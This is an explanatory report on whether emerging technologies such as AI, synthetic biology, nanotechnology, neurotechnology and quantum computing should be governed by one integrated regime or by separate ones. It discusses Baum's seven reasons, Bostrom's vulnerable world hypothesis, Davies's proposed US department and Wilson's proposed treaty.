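# One regime for all emerging technologies, or a separate regime for each

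## What emerging technologies are and who governs them now

Emerging technologies are new or still in development, and nobody yet knows their uses, benefits and harms well. Current examples include artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology (designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones), nanotechnology (making materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre), neurotechnology (devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system) and quantum computing (computing with quantum states, which could make certain calculations far faster than on any ordinary machine). Most governments handle these fields separately, through different laws and agencies. Some researchers think a single set of rules and bodies should cover them all. Others think the fields differ too much for that, or that the existing bodies mainly need someone to coordinate them.

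### The terms

Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) offer a careful definition from innovation studies in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* They name five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence (the field holds together over time), prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. They add that most of the impact lies in the future, so people who write rules for an emerging technology must rely largely on forecasts.

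These attributes also fade. A technology that everyone uses and understands is no longer emerging, so the fields covered by a regime for "all emerging technologies" would change, and somebody would have to decide when each one enters and leaves. Experts' lists already differ. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), the law and ethics scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach included geoengineering, robotics and regenerative medicine. In a later presentation, Winickoff, of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies), gave "immersive technologies like the metaverse" as an example.

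The term "regime" comes from the study of international relations. Krasner (1982), in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, defined international regimes as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge" in some area. This report uses the word slightly more concretely, to mean the rules, bodies and decision procedures that together govern a subject, within a country or between countries. A regime is therefore broader than a statute. For example, a country's regime for nanomaterials includes its chemicals law, the agency that applies it and any voluntary codes the industry follows.

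Integrated governance means one regime for all emerging technologies. Piecemeal governance means several regimes, each covering one technology, type of product or sector. The contrast comes from Seth Baum, a risk researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whose *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance* (2013) set a single regime against "a piecemeal approach of several regimes each covering one technology". Baum meant "piecemeal" as a criticism, but the word also works as a plain description. Coordination is a middle option that keeps the separate regimes but has some body or procedure align them. Marchant and Wallach proposed Governance Coordination Committees to do this, without the power to override the regulators. Each committee would cover a single technology, so it would coordinate mostly within a field and only incidentally across fields.

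### Degrees of integration

"One regime" can mean several things, some of them much more drastic than others.

Shared principles are the mildest form of a single regime. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements for every field: build values into the innovation process, improve foresight and technology assessment, engage the public, keep regulation adaptive, and cooperate internationally. Ministers welcomed it at an OECD meeting on science and technology policy that year. It took no power from any agency and gives countries wide discretion over how to apply it. The OECD expects the elements to look different for quantum computing, where most of the risks are still speculative, than for synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun.

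Regimes could go further by sharing functions. A shared function is a task that every regime needs, such as forecasting or protecting whistleblowers, and that one office could perform for all of them while each kept its own rules. Baum asked for several shared functions, including one forecasting operation and one whistleblowing policy, and a government could set these up without merging anything else.

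Creating a single agency is a different reform from passing a single statute. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies separate statutes to air, water and chemicals, while authorities in 27 member states help to enforce the EU's AI Act, which is one statute. A government could merge all its technology regulators and leave every technology-specific rule intact, or pass a common statute and leave enforcement as scattered as before.

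A single treaty would extend the one-regime approach to international law. Baum pointed to his colleague Grant Wilson, who had argued for using international law to reduce catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and they usually carry it out through domestic law, so each would still have to choose which agencies and statutes to use.

### Two problems of timing

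Any regime, whatever its degree of integration, runs into two difficulties that writers on technology policy have discussed for decades.

One difficulty in governing emerging technologies is the pacing problem. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) credits Marchant with describing it in 2011 as a growing gap between the pace of science and technology and the slower response of legal and ethical oversight. Legislators draft a law for current technology, the technology changes while they negotiate, and the law is out of date when it takes effect. Marchant and Wallach thought the gap was widening because the technologies were speeding up while regulatory oversight seemed to be slowing down.

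The EU's Biotech Act shows how long legislation normally takes. The European Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025 as a regulation and a directive (Council of the EU, *European Biotech Act I Regulation*, 2026). Six months later, health ministers agreed a negotiating position on the directive, the narrower of the two (Council of the EU, *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council (Health), 16 June 2026*, 2026). They also held their first policy debate on the regulation (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive*). In late November the Act was still going through the legislature, although nobody had blocked it.

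The other difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, factories, habits and investments depend on the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. For example, a regulator deciding whether to restrict a new nanomaterial would have almost no toxicology data in the material's second year on the market. By the fifteenth year there would be plenty of data, but half the country's paint would contain the material.

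The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma call for different remedies, though people often mention them together. Faster lawmaking would solve the pacing problem if it were the only problem, but the Collingridge dilemma means that lawmakers who act sooner have worse information. A single regime for all emerging technologies would already exist when a new field appeared, which would save years of legislating, but its rules would have been written before anyone knew about that field. A law written for one technology can fit it better but would come later.

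The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) proposes "upstream" governance, in which funders, researchers, companies and the public discuss a technology's likely effects while it is still in development and adjust the research accordingly. Because predicting a particular technology's path is difficult or even impossible, the chapter recommends exploring several possible paths. It also recommends a common framework across technologies but warns against a "one-size-fits-all approach", so supporters of a single regime and supporters of separate regimes can both cite it.

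### Who governs what in late 2026

The table gives the main instruments for each field, with the year of adoption (several have been amended since). "Older law" means that most of the binding rules come from general legislation that was not written with the technology in mind.

| | United States | European Union | China | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | No general federal statute; older law, plus some state acts | AI Act (2024), binding | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023), binding | OECD recommendation (2019), not binding; Council of Europe convention (2024), binding only on states that ratify |
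| **Synthetic biology** | Older law, split between three agencies | Directive on genetically modified organisms (2001), binding; Biotech Act proposed | Biosecurity Law (2020), binding | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and Cartagena Protocol (2000), binding on parties |
| **Nanomaterials** | Older law on chemicals, plus an EPA reporting rule (2017), binding | Chemicals regulation with added data duties for nanomaterials (2018), binding | Older law on new chemicals | **No binding rule**; OECD recommendation on safety testing (2013) |
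| **Neurotechnology** | Older law on medical devices, consumer products and advertising | Medical Devices Regulation (2017), binding | Older law on medical devices; research ethics guideline (2024), not binding | **No binding rule**; OECD (2019) and UNESCO (2025) recommendations |
| **Quantum computing** | Export controls (2024) and encryption planning by federal agencies (2022), binding | Export controls (2025), binding; Quantum Act proposed | Export licensing for quantum encryption technology (2020), binding | **No binding rule** |

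*Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US has met each new technology by adapting existing statutes, then adding guidance documents, small regulatory changes and voluntary programmes. Private bodies supply further soft law, meaning codes and standards that set expectations but that no government can directly enforce. Biotechnology is the best-known case of this pattern. Since 1986, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EPA and the Department of Agriculture have divided oversight of its products under existing laws.

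Marchant and colleagues sort quantum rules, in the US and elsewhere, into three kinds: controls to stop the technology from leaking abroad, protection of critical systems against a future quantum computer that could break today's encryption, and national strategies for public investment. Most of these rules do not concern product safety. By 2024 governments had invested over $40 billion in quantum technologies, of which China accounted for more than $15 billion.

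The EU seems to be moving towards one act per technology, but the acts have different purposes. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses and puts duties on developers and users. The Commission designed the Biotech Act mainly to make European industry more competitive, though the draft also contains biosecurity measures. The draft would cut the standard time for a clinical trial's initial authorisation from 75 days to 47, according to Metro.cz's *Biotech Act*. The Quantum Act, which the Commission proposed on 25 November 2026, is also largely industrial policy. The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* lists the act's pillars as research excellence, bringing the technology into use, and secure systems and supplies. Parliament and the Council must both approve the act, and it has no fixed budget, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes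 Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

The quantum proposal does contain one binding requirement. Starting six months after the law enters into force, public administrations under the EU's main cybersecurity directive would have to include post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) in certain digital purchases, according to InfoCom's *Κομισιόν* (2026). If no suitable product exists, the buyer would have to draw up a transition plan. Anyone merging the three acts would therefore be combining industrial promotion with risk control, and would have to decide which one the combined regime was for.

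The EU's approach is also less tidy than "one act per technology" suggests. The Commission explained in a reply published by the European Parliament (2026) that it had put health biotechnology first because of urgency, and that a second Biotech Act for other sectors would follow. Parliament adopted separate rules for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026, described in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), so even the rules for synthetic biology are partly piecemeal. The EU is, however, preparing to integrate funding across technologies well before it integrates the rules. The Commission's proposed Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would buy shares in quantum technology, AI, semiconductor, biotechnology and cybersecurity companies.

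Most of the international instruments are recommendations. Synthetic biology is the exception, because it is covered by two binding treaties that were not written specifically for it. One bans biological weapons, and the other covers the movement of living modified organisms across borders. China has binding rules written for AI and for biosecurity, and it also requires ethics review for research in many fields. That review is one of the few binding functions anywhere that applies across technologies.

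### One product, many regulators

The rows of the table also overlap in practice when separate technologies combine in a single product, which is known as convergence. Suppose a US company, subject to the oversight bodies that exist today, develops a brain implant for paralysed patients. Electrodes, coated with carbon nanotubes for a cleaner recording, pick up signals from the part of the brain that plans movement, and AI software translates them into the motion of a cursor.

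The Occupational Safety and Health Administration is responsible for the safety of the workers who handle the nanotubes in the coating. The EPA regulates new chemical substances, but its main chemicals statute exempts material made for use in a medical device. If the supplier also sells the same nanotubes to a battery maker, the EPA has authority over that batch because it is not intended for a medical device.

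The FDA and an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must both permit a trial before surgeons can implant a device with this level of risk in a volunteer. The FDA then reviews the finished implant as one device, including its electrodes, software and coating. The software adds a difficulty because the company will want to retrain its AI model after approval. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a plan for such changes in advance, but a significant change outside the plan can require another review.

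Other federal bodies also make decisions that affect the implant. Because it transmits by radio, the Federal Communications Commission must authorise the transmitter. The implant also produces data about a patient's brain. When a hospital holds the data, the Department of Health and Human Services enforces medical privacy rules. When the company holds them outside those rules, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair handling. The FTC also polices much of the advertising. Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, decides whether to pay for the implant, which may determine whether the product survives. To sell abroad, the company has to check the Commerce Department's export rules.

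Despite this long list, the implant is the easy case, because the FDA is the main regulator and reviews the whole device. The company might instead sell gamers a headset that needs no surgery and sends a weak current through the skull to sharpen attention. *Imagining Governance for Emerging Technologies*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a team working under the US National Academy of Medicine, studied devices of this type. The FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the FTC all shape their use, but a headset marketed as an aid to focus can reach customers without FDA regulation. The article imagines a ninth-grader who wears one to play computer games and a younger brother who borrows it. In the EU, by contrast, the Medical Devices Regulation covers equipment for stimulating the brain through the skull even when the maker claims no medical purpose. The team also criticised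 health regulators more broadly, because they generally try to prevent harm to individuals and seldom consider harm to society as a whole. If employers began to expect their staff to wear such headsets, it is hard to say which of the three US agencies would be responsible for noticing.

People draw three conclusions from this arrangement. Baum and other supporters of integration want one regime to cover every emerging technology. They argue that the fields pose the same governing tasks, and that doing each task once would be cheaper and leave fewer gaps. Defenders of separate governance argue that each field needs its own rules and regulators because the risks, products and necessary expertise differ so much. Advocates of coordination, including Marchant and Wallach, would keep the separate regimes and add a body to find the gaps and contradictions between them and press the regulators to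 deal with them.

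## Seven reasons for a single regime

Baum's argument for a single regime came out of the Society for Risk Analysis's annual meeting in December 2012, where several sessions dealt with governing emerging technologies. Each talk was nominally about one technology, usually synthetic biology or nanotechnology, but Baum thought most of the ideas would have applied equally well to any other. Six weeks later he published an essay arguing that a single regime would be much more efficient and effective than several.

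The Society for Risk Analysis' *2012 Annual Meeting Final Program* (2012) fits his description. The organisers scheduled a session on risk assessment and governance for nanomaterials on the Monday, and a two-part session on the governance of synthetic biology on the Tuesday. Baum chaired a session in which one speaker discussed genetically engineered mosquitoes and another the politics of disclosure in nanotechnology. Paddock and Masterton, of George Washington University Law School, were also thinking about integration. Their talk was called "An integrated framework for governing emerging technologies", although the organisers put it in one of the synthetic biology sessions.

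People working on ethics had noticed the same overlap. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Emerging biotechnologies* says that the council, a British advisory body, began looking at synthetic biology and nanotechnology in 2009 and soon decided that they raised similar issues, which it could usefully consider together. Lab Manager's *New Report Calls for Broad Ethics of Emerging Technologies* describes another group that wanted one ethical framework across technologies instead of a new kind of ethics for each. Both support Baum's observation more than his conclusion, since a shared list of ethical questions is far easier to set up than a shared regulator.

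### The seven reasons

Baum's first reason is forecasting. A regime needs some idea of which technologies could emerge, and predicting them is hard enough to have its own research field and journal. Since every new technology comes out of some process of research and development, one good forecasting operation could serve every field. It could also look for technologies that no separate regime would, since forecasters employed by a nanotechnology regime, for example, have little reason to search for whatever comes after nanotechnology. This argument assumes that skill in forecasting lies mostly in method and carries over between subjects. If it lies mostly in knowing the subject, the central office would just house separate forecasters for each field.

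The second reason is that a legislature creating a single regime would go through the political process only once. Similar interest groups gather around each technology: campaigners worried about disasters, universities defending academic freedom, companies seeking a competitive advantage and laboratories seeking funding. Legislators vary in how much science they understand, and passing any law is hard. The EU's Biotech Act was still unfinished almost a year after the Commission proposed it, so a single regime could save years for each new field.

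The same applies to treaties. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) lists "treaty fatigue" as an obstacle to the treaty it proposes, because some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, and some rich ones dislike international law or do not want to spend more on it. This would be a bigger obstacle to five treaties. However, the political argument works only if legislators and governments hand over authority for technologies that do not exist yet. If they insisted on a new vote whenever a field was added, the same fight would come back each time.

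Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have to work together in each field. Baum concedes that each technology will need some relationships of its own, and claims only that the process of forming and using them is similar across technologies. The argument is stronger where the same parties work in several fields. A university with laboratories in all five fields in this report's table could deal with one regulator that already knew it, instead of five that did not. This would help much only if people were willing to trust an institution, and not just the official who understands their work.

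The fourth reason concerns dual-use technology, which people can use for both benefit and harm. Synthetic biology, for example, could produce new vaccines or new pathogens. Regulators have to weigh the benefits against the harms and decide whether to apply a precautionary principle, a rule that allows or requires them to act before anyone has proved a serious harm. Baum thinks this evaluation is similar for any technology, so one group of experts could get good at it and do it for all of them.

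A single group could also be more consistent. Separate regulators may demand proof of safety in one field and proof of harm in another, for risks of about the same size, simply because their statutes date from different decades. Experts in any field will ask how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and what society would lose by stopping the work. But the argument for a single group also requires that the ability to answer those questions carry over from one field to another.

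Baum's fifth reason, that research and development drives the risk, also explains which risks his regime would cover. The harms differ between fields (novel pathogens in one, novel toxic materials in another), but they all start with researchers and developers. Climate change and biodiversity loss come from the everyday actions of people all over the world, so they need a different kind of governance. A regime for emerging technologies could focus on a much smaller group, using tools that work in any field, such as conditions on grants or the ethics review that China already requires in many fields.

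This assumes that regulators can deal with the danger while only the developers have the technology. That is reasonable for an engineered virus that might leak from a laboratory, but much less so for a nanomaterial in paint used across a country or a brain-stimulating headset that employers expect their staff to wear, because any harm from these would come from ordinary use.

The next reason is lab transparency. Nobody can steer research without knowing which laboratories are doing it, and laboratories in every field have similar motives for secrecy. They want to be first to publish, patent or reach the market, and they want to keep regulators away. Baum proposes one standard for transparency and one protocol for monitoring laboratories while protecting their commercial secrets. A common standard would also prevent a laboratory working between two fields from classifying its project under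 the one with looser rules, an advantage Baum does not mention. The difficulty is that inspectors would have to look for much the same things in every laboratory, even though a freezer of virus samples has little in common with a hall of computer chips.

The last reason is whistleblowing. Baum asks the reader to imagine a researcher who sees a colleague developing something very dangerous and wants to stop it, while the laboratory wants it kept quiet. The researcher's position is much the same whether the colleague is a biologist or a programmer. With one policy, and one outreach programme to explain it, researchers would not have to work out which statute covered the hazard before deciding whether it was safe to speak. People in a new field would be protected from the start. Of the seven reasons, this one depends least on the technologies being alike, because whistleblower protection is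 mostly employment law, which covers whom an employee may tell and what the employer may not do in return. Even under a single policy, though, the report would have to reach someone who can judge it.

### From shared functions to a single regime

Baum gives each reason a single paragraph, puts no figures on the savings and answers no objections. The reasons nevertheless have a common structure, which he leaves mostly implicit:

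1. Every regime for an emerging technology needs a certain function, such as forecasting.
2. That function is similar from one technology to the next.
3. So governments should build it once and use it for all of them.

The second step depends on how similar the functions are. Two functions that share 40% of their work could be called similar, but the case for building them once is much stronger if they share 90%. Baum does not try to measure the overlap for any of the seven.

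The conclusion also stops short of a single regime, because governments can share functions without merging anything else. To argue for one regime, Baum needs a reason to house the functions together. He calls his reasons "interrelated" without explaining how. One plausible explanation is that inspectors and whistleblowers learn what laboratories are doing, which forecasters and the experts who judge dual-use research need to know. If different agencies perform these functions, confidentiality rules and rivalry may keep them from sharing the information. This is a decent argument for putting the functions that gather and use information in one agency, but a much weaker one for merging the rules on, say, implants and industrial chemicals.

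### A worked example of the costs

Even where functions overlap heavily, merging regimes has a cost of its own. The following example uses invented numbers and only illustrates the logic.

Suppose there are n technologies to govern. The shared functions cost F. Each technology also needs its own rules and experts, which cost s. Putting technologies under one roof adds complexity, because managers have to settle priorities between them, keep their rules consistent and divide up staff and money. Let that cost c for each pair of technologies. With n technologies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

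- Separate regimes cost n(F + s).
- One regime costs F + ns + cn(n − 1)/2.
- The saving from one regime is the difference, (n − 1)(F − cn/2).

The specific cost s drops out, since governments pay it either way. The factor n − 1 is the number of duplicate sets of shared functions that the merger removes. The other factor is what removing each duplicate is worth after paying for the complexity, and it shrinks as n grows. With F = 10 and c = 2, the results are:

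| Technologies | Duplication removed | Complexity added | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | **20** |
| 6 | 50 | 30 | **20** |
| 8 | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 12 | 110 | 132 | −22 |

The saving peaks at 20 for five or six technologies, falls to zero at ten and then becomes a loss. But a government can merge some regimes and not others. With ten technologies, two regimes of five each would save 40, and three regimes (covering three, three and four technologies) would save 46. Even with five technologies, one regime for three and another for two would save 22, slightly more than a single regime for all five. On these numbers, the shared functions justify merging into medium-sized regimes rather than a single one.

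The result depends on how similar the functions are. If only half of the work in F were common, and the other half had to be done separately for each technology, F would fall to 5, and a single regime for five technologies would save nothing.

A supporter of one regime could fairly object to the pairwise cost, since large organisations create divisions so that everybody does not have to deal with everybody else. If each technology after the first added a flat cost of 2, one regime for ten technologies would save 72, and the saving would grow with every field added. Alternatively, regimes could stay separate and share a common office. If connecting each of the ten to that office cost 3, they would save 60 without merging. That is more than any merger would save under the pairwise assumption, but less than the single regime would save under the flat one. The choice therefore depends heavily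 on how costs actually change when governments merge agencies.

### The argument from coverage

Baum's other argument is that one regime would reach every technology and every issue. In 2013 he complained that only a few technologies had governance programmes, and that these programmes left many important benefits and risks unattended. This is slightly at odds with the argument from efficiency, because merging saves most when many regimes are doing the same work, and Baum's complaint is that most of the regimes do not exist. The two arguments fit together better as a claim that governments will need many more regimes than they have, and that building a single regime now would be cheaper than adding each of the separate ones late.

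His colleague Grant Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, made the same complaint about treaties. Emerging technologies do not fit neatly into existing international regimes, so countries are more or less free to develop them without practical safeguards. There are gaps even in the regulation of biotechnology, which several treaties touch on. Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, pointed out that the Convention on Biological Diversity requires countries to regulate or control living modified organisms but does not specify how laboratories must contain them. The Cartagena Protocol mainly covers trade and leaves out much of what happens inside a country's own laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention exempts peaceful work and has no formal system for verifying compliance.

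International organisations have similar limits. Wilson and Baum noted that AI and geoengineering fall outside the World Health Organization's public health mandate, while an engineered virus seems to fall outside the UN Environment Programme's. Much of this is still true in late 2026, and nanomaterials, neurotechnology and quantum computing have no binding international rules of their own.

Some of these gaps would remain after a merger, however. The biological treaties already apply to the dangerous field but require too little of laboratories, and a treaty with a wider scope could require just as little. A statute could give a regulator authority over "all emerging technologies" in one sentence, but the regulator could not oversee a new field in practice without staff who understood it.

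The demand for coverage is more convincing as a demand for something permanent. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, a paper from GovAI, which specialises in AI governance, treats responding to innovation as a general problem and uses four areas of technology as examples. In each area, the analysis is complex, consensus is hard to build, and governments need institutions that let them act in advance. The paper calls for new, standing international frameworks. This is close to Baum's position, although the plural "frameworks" leaves room for more than one regime.

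### A danger from any field

Coverage matters most if the worst danger could come from a field that nobody is watching. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

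The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

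Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could do this:

- It could make mass destruction easy. He imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery.
- It could give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first.
- It could tempt a great many people into slightly damaging acts that add up to a catastrophe, as in a far worse version of global warming.
- It could carry a hidden risk that its developers miss. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, give or take 2. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

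If Bostrom is right, separate regimes have a serious weakness, because each one guards against dangers in a field that somebody has already thought to regulate, and the black ball may come from another field. Building a regime after the danger appears may be too slow, since international agreements can take decades and a dangerous discovery could be misused within hours or days.

But the hypothesis supports Baum's regime less directly than it seems to. Bostrom's general remedies are extremely effective policing, which would probably need constant surveillance of everyone, and global governance strong enough to make states comply. An institution that forecasts technologies, monitors laboratories and protects whistleblowers would provide neither. Two of Bostrom's four cases also weaken Baum's fifth reason, because the danger no longer lies with a small group of researchers when anyone can build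 the weapon or when millions of people each do a little damage. In those cases, control over research would mainly delay the danger. Bostrom mentions that, for several years, only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a new technology, and that screening their staff more closely during that time would reduce the risk.

In practice he would accept starting piecemeal. He suggests patching the domains where black balls seem most likely, for instance by tracking key materials and equipment in biotechnology, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and improving whistleblower systems. He warns that such patches cover only some scenarios and may not last.

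How much a general regime adds to those patches depends on how well people can guess where the danger lies. Bostrom supposes that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour before anyone draws them. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the danger lay in AI and biotechnology. Two good regimes could then address nearly all of it. A general regime would add at most the last tenth, less any protection lost by drawing attention away from those two fields. If the danger were instead spread evenly over twenty fields, two regimes would reach only a tenth of it.

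In a note for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum wrote that an integrated regime would also help with risks smaller than global catastrophes. He added that he considers global catastrophic risks the most important, but that not every emerging technology poses them.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and pointed to the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom accepts that these downsides exist. He notes that if a bad ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, no rival would be left to show a better way. A single regime for emerging technologies would have a milder form of the same weakness, because a mistake in one of its common standards would affect every field at once.

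## Designs for a single regime: a national department and a world treaty

Baum's essay argued for a single regime but did not design one. J. Clarence Davies, a political scientist, outlined a design for a new US department in 2009, and Grant Wilson proposed a world treaty in 2013. Davies mainly wanted to regulate products, while Wilson wanted to prevent global catastrophes.

### A department for products

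Davies helped write the plan that created the EPA in 1970, and he wrote the original version of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on chemicals. In *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, Davies (2009) judged that the federal health and safety agencies ranged from "very weak to useless".

Part of the problem was a lack of money. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was responsible for more than half of the nanotechnology products in one inventory, but had spent only $20,000 on the subject, for a literature search. Davies also blamed the laws. The EPA had to show that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before it could demand the data needed to assess that risk. It also treated most nanomaterials as existing chemicals because their molecular structure was not new, even though size alone can change how a material behaves. Aluminium, for example, is safe in a can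 but highly explosive when nano-sized.

These faults are a better argument for a new chemicals law than for a new department. Congress amended the Act in 2016 to let the EPA order tests without first showing a risk, and it did not need to merge any agencies. Davies had also wanted the Act modernised quickly, but he thought such changes would not be enough for future technologies.

He argued for merging agencies because regulators of different products could share research on risks and a system for spotting harm. Small agencies, he said, used all their resources to survive and do the minimum the law required, so nobody was free to look at new problems. They were also easier to cut. He added that good scientists mostly preferred working for a scientific agency to working for a regulator.

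His Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection would absorb six agencies and add several new units. The table gives his estimates, based on the agencies' size at the time.

| Part of the department | Main work | Staff | Yearly budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution, chemicals, pesticides | 17,300 | 7,500 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Oceans, weather, climate | 12,300 | 3,250 |
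| US Geological Survey | Land, water, natural hazards | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Workplace rules | 2,000 | 500 |
| National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health | Research on workplace hazards | 1,409 | 265 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Consumer products | 400 | 65 |
| Additions | Forecasting, technology assessment, health monitoring and other new work | 1,700 | 5,075 |
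| **Total** | | **43,609** | **18,155** |

Baum hoped a single regime would save effort. Davies was proposing an expansion as much as a merger. He budgeted about $5 billion a year more than the six agencies were getting, most of it for research. *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology*, a shorter version of his plan published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the proposed department as a science agency with a strong regulatory component. He expected research and monitoring each to be larger than oversight, but his figures give oversight 18,200 staff, more than either of the other two.

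The department's first task would be to regulate products. Manufacturers would write a "sustainability plan" for each product, describing its contents, its potential harms and how people would use and dispose of it. For books, furniture and most other goods (probably 70–90% of everything on sale), they would only have to keep the plan on file, or would not need one. Some household cleaners would need a warning label. Pesticides and other risky products would need a government review before sale, with the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The government could halt sales of a suspect product while it investigated.

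Davies chose to regulate products because the same material can be dangerous in one product and harmless in another. Some carbon nanotubes might damage the lungs as asbestos does, but a manufacturer could avoid the problem by binding them into the plastic of a car body.

The department would also control pollution and monitor its effects. Each factory would need one environmental permit, as in the EU, instead of dozens. Because tests before sale would miss some harms, officials would watch for signs of unexplained illness, such as a jump in emergency room visits.

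Its remaining task, technology assessment, would mean studying a whole technology's effects on society while there was still time to influence them. Davies suggested "social impact statements", modelled on the environmental impact statements that government projects already need. But he did not want to regulate technologies as such, apart from a few like nuclear power.

Davies's design has one clear advantage over Baum's, which is that nobody would have to decide which technologies counted as emerging, because a chainsaw and a nanotube car part would go through the same procedure. But the department would have most of its power only once there was a product to review. An engineered virus in a university freezer is not for sale, so the department would regulate that laboratory mainly as a workplace. The sustainability plans would cover mechanical, chemical and biological risks, categories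 that poorly describe what can go wrong with a chatbot. Davies also left out the FDA, so the brain implant described earlier would still go to a separate regulator.

Davies admitted that large organisations can be slow and rigid. He proposed giving many of the department's parts considerable independence, but the more independent they were, the less the merger would differ from coordination between separate agencies. He expected many of the changes to take a decade or more. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Former EPA Official Calls For New Environmental & Consumer Protection Agency*, his colleague David Rejeski pointed out that the EPA had also seemed far-fetched before 1970, but Congress has never created the department.

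### A treaty against catastrophes

Wilson proposed one binding treaty. He had considered extending the existing biological treaties piece by piece, but concluded that states would have to transform them radically. The new treaty would begin with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, partly because he expected the three to converge, and states could add other technologies later. It would have to be global, since researchers could otherwise move to a country without rules. The physicist Richard Seed, for example, had threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

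One of Wilson's own examples, swarms of microscopic robots that search for oil underground, shows how the clauses would fit together. Suppose that a company has built a prototype, and that its robots can make copies of themselves. (The copying and the company are additions to Wilson's example.)

Oversight would begin with laboratories. An international body of experts would set a danger threshold, and any laboratory above it would have to register, give notice of certain experiments and open its records to international inspectors. Laboratories that broke the safety rules would face substantial fines, and governments that had failed to regulate laboratories properly would be liable for significant damage. Wilson also wanted states to allow only as many of these laboratories as regulators could effectively oversee.

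The company's scientists would also have to train in the risks of their field and follow a code of conduct, which a professional body modelled on American bar associations would enforce. Like lawyers, they would have to report colleagues who broke the rules. If they wanted to publish the robots' design, a committee would weigh the benefits against the danger. It could make them remove sensitive details but could not suppress the whole paper.

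The next step would be to decide whether the robots were too dangerous to develop. Wilson relied on the precautionary principle, which is much weaker in some treaties than in others. The UN climate convention says states should not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing action, but it does not oblige them to act on this principle. A World Trade Organization agreement lets states restrict some imports while the evidence is incomplete, so each state can choose its own level of protection. Wilson thought neither version was adequate for catastrophic risks, because a disaster that began in one careless state would reach all the others.

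He wanted every member state to have a binding duty to act once the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, a test he took from European Commission guidance. Each state would have to regulate the robots as the treaty required, or ban them until scientists had studied the risks further. The company would have to rebut the concern before it could continue.

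When no amount of research would produce a probability, Wilson suggested that the experts look at the worst case, however unlikely, and require any precautions that cost little. For the robots, one such precaution might be a power source that runs down after a week. A stricter option was to restrict the technology until there was proof that any harm would fall short of a global catastrophe.

Wilson modeled the expert body partly on the EPA. The body could require permits, set laboratory rules, ban technologies and punish violations that had not yet hurt anyone. Its members would include lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society as well as scientists. They would have to invite and consider public comments before any major decision that was not urgent. The treaty would also set up a public forum to discuss which technologies people wanted at all, and campaign groups could observe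 the member states' meetings.

People who disagreed about the robots could go to court, but Wilson thought ordinary courts handled such risks badly. Many US federal judges ask whether expert evidence is testable and generally accepted among scientists. Nobody can safely test a prediction of global catastrophe, and scientists seldom agree that a very unlikely catastrophe will happen. Wilson proposed either national "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions, or an international court where citizens could bring cases. The judges would preferably be lawyers who understood the science.

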